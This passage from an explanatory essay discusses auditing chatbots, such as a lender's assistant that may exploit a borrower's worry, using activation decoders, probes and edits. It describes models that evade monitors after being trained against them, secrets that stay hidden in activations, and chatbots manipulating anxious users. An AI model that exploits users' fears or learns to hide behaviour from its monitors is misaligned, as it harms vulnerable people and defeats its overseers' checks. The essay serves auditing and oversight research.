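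A supportive chatbot and an exploitative one could produce the same figures for how often they mention free debt advice. The edit shows that the inference affects the answers, but the auditor still has to read them and judge whether they exploit the borrower's worry or help her with it.

An auditor could try to read something more specific than worry, such as the chatbot's strategy. If a decoder produced "this borrower is easy to hurry", that would be evidence of exploitation. Current decoders are still some way from doing this. Karvonen and colleagues tested theirs on models that had learned to give risky financial, medical or sporting advice. An auditing agent using the decoder averaged 2 out of 5, the score for identifying the subject of the bad advice. A higher score required noticing that something was wrong with the model itself, which may not have been possible because most of these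 models behaved normally outside their subject. Even so, identifying the subject would not help a lender's auditor, who already knows that the chatbot gives financial advice.

Reversal isn't certain proof either. Yan and colleagues didn't check whether a probe could still find the cued group after their edits, so the edits may have hidden a tendency without removing it. This matters more to a developer who wants a permanent repair than to an auditor who wants to know what caused an answer.

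### What monitoring can miss or damage

Most internal methods find only what the auditor asks about. Holmov and colleagues had to choose 13 attributes before they began. The sparse autoencoder splits up activations without a list of attributes, but its results fell to chance when Balasubramanian and Feizi didn't filter its labels for words about gender. Their own method can search for themes that nobody has named, but it needs similar text for comparison. It did badly on congressional bills until they added legal documents to its collection. An auditor could rely less on attributes chosen in advance by starting from unexplained differences in the answers and then looking for an internal cause, though she would still miss whatever her test messages didn't trigger.

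Monitoring can also reduce users' privacy, because an audit could record a model's passing guess that a borrower is frightened as a label in a file. Holmov and colleagues acknowledge that their method could help someone profile users, and say that nobody should use its readings to make decisions about individuals. An auditor can limit the damage by keeping only totals or by working with volunteers' chats. Relying on volunteers makes it harder to find harm to a rare group, because the most vulnerable borrowers may be the least likely to volunteer.

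A greater danger is that a developer trains the chatbot until the monitor stops raising alerts. The model might then stop exploiting worry, or represent worry in a way the monitor can't detect. Cywiński's models don't show which is more likely, because their training penalised what they said about gender, not what a probe could detect. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) confirms with similar models that a secret can be recovered from activations even when it is absent from the replies. It also describes decoders that fail to detect particular concepts after further training, so the monitor can fail even if the model hasn't changed.

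Keeping some instruments out of training and using them only for audits protects against a model learning to evade a particular probe. It protects less well if the developer sees every failed audit and keeps adjusting the model until it passes, because this also selects for models that evade the probe, though more slowly.

### Who has the access

Cywiński and colleagues note that outside auditors generally have only black-box access to models before release. Many can't write the start of a model's reply, a technique that was enough to expose the secret gender. Academics have full access to open models but usually lack the records of real users that would reveal harm to a rare group. The developer of a closed model has the activations and may have the conversations, but it has a commercial interest in the result.

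Outside evaluators working inside the companies could fill part of this gap. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic committed to having them. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. Both promises are voluntary and were made in a debate about how fast to develop AI, not how chatbots treat their users. To be useful for the audits described here, embedded evaluators would need to edit activations, examine real conversations under privacy rules, compare versions of a model from before and after training on users' approval, and publish results that the company disliked.

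Even that wouldn't cover the lender if its chatbot runs on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. An evaluator at the developer could find that the model represents a borrower's worry and can act on it, but the lender may have written the instructions to close a sale tonight. The evaluator would have the model's activations but not the lender's sales figures. An authority investigating a borrower's complaint would need to compel both companies to cooperate and then run the lender's instructions on the version of the model that the borrower used.
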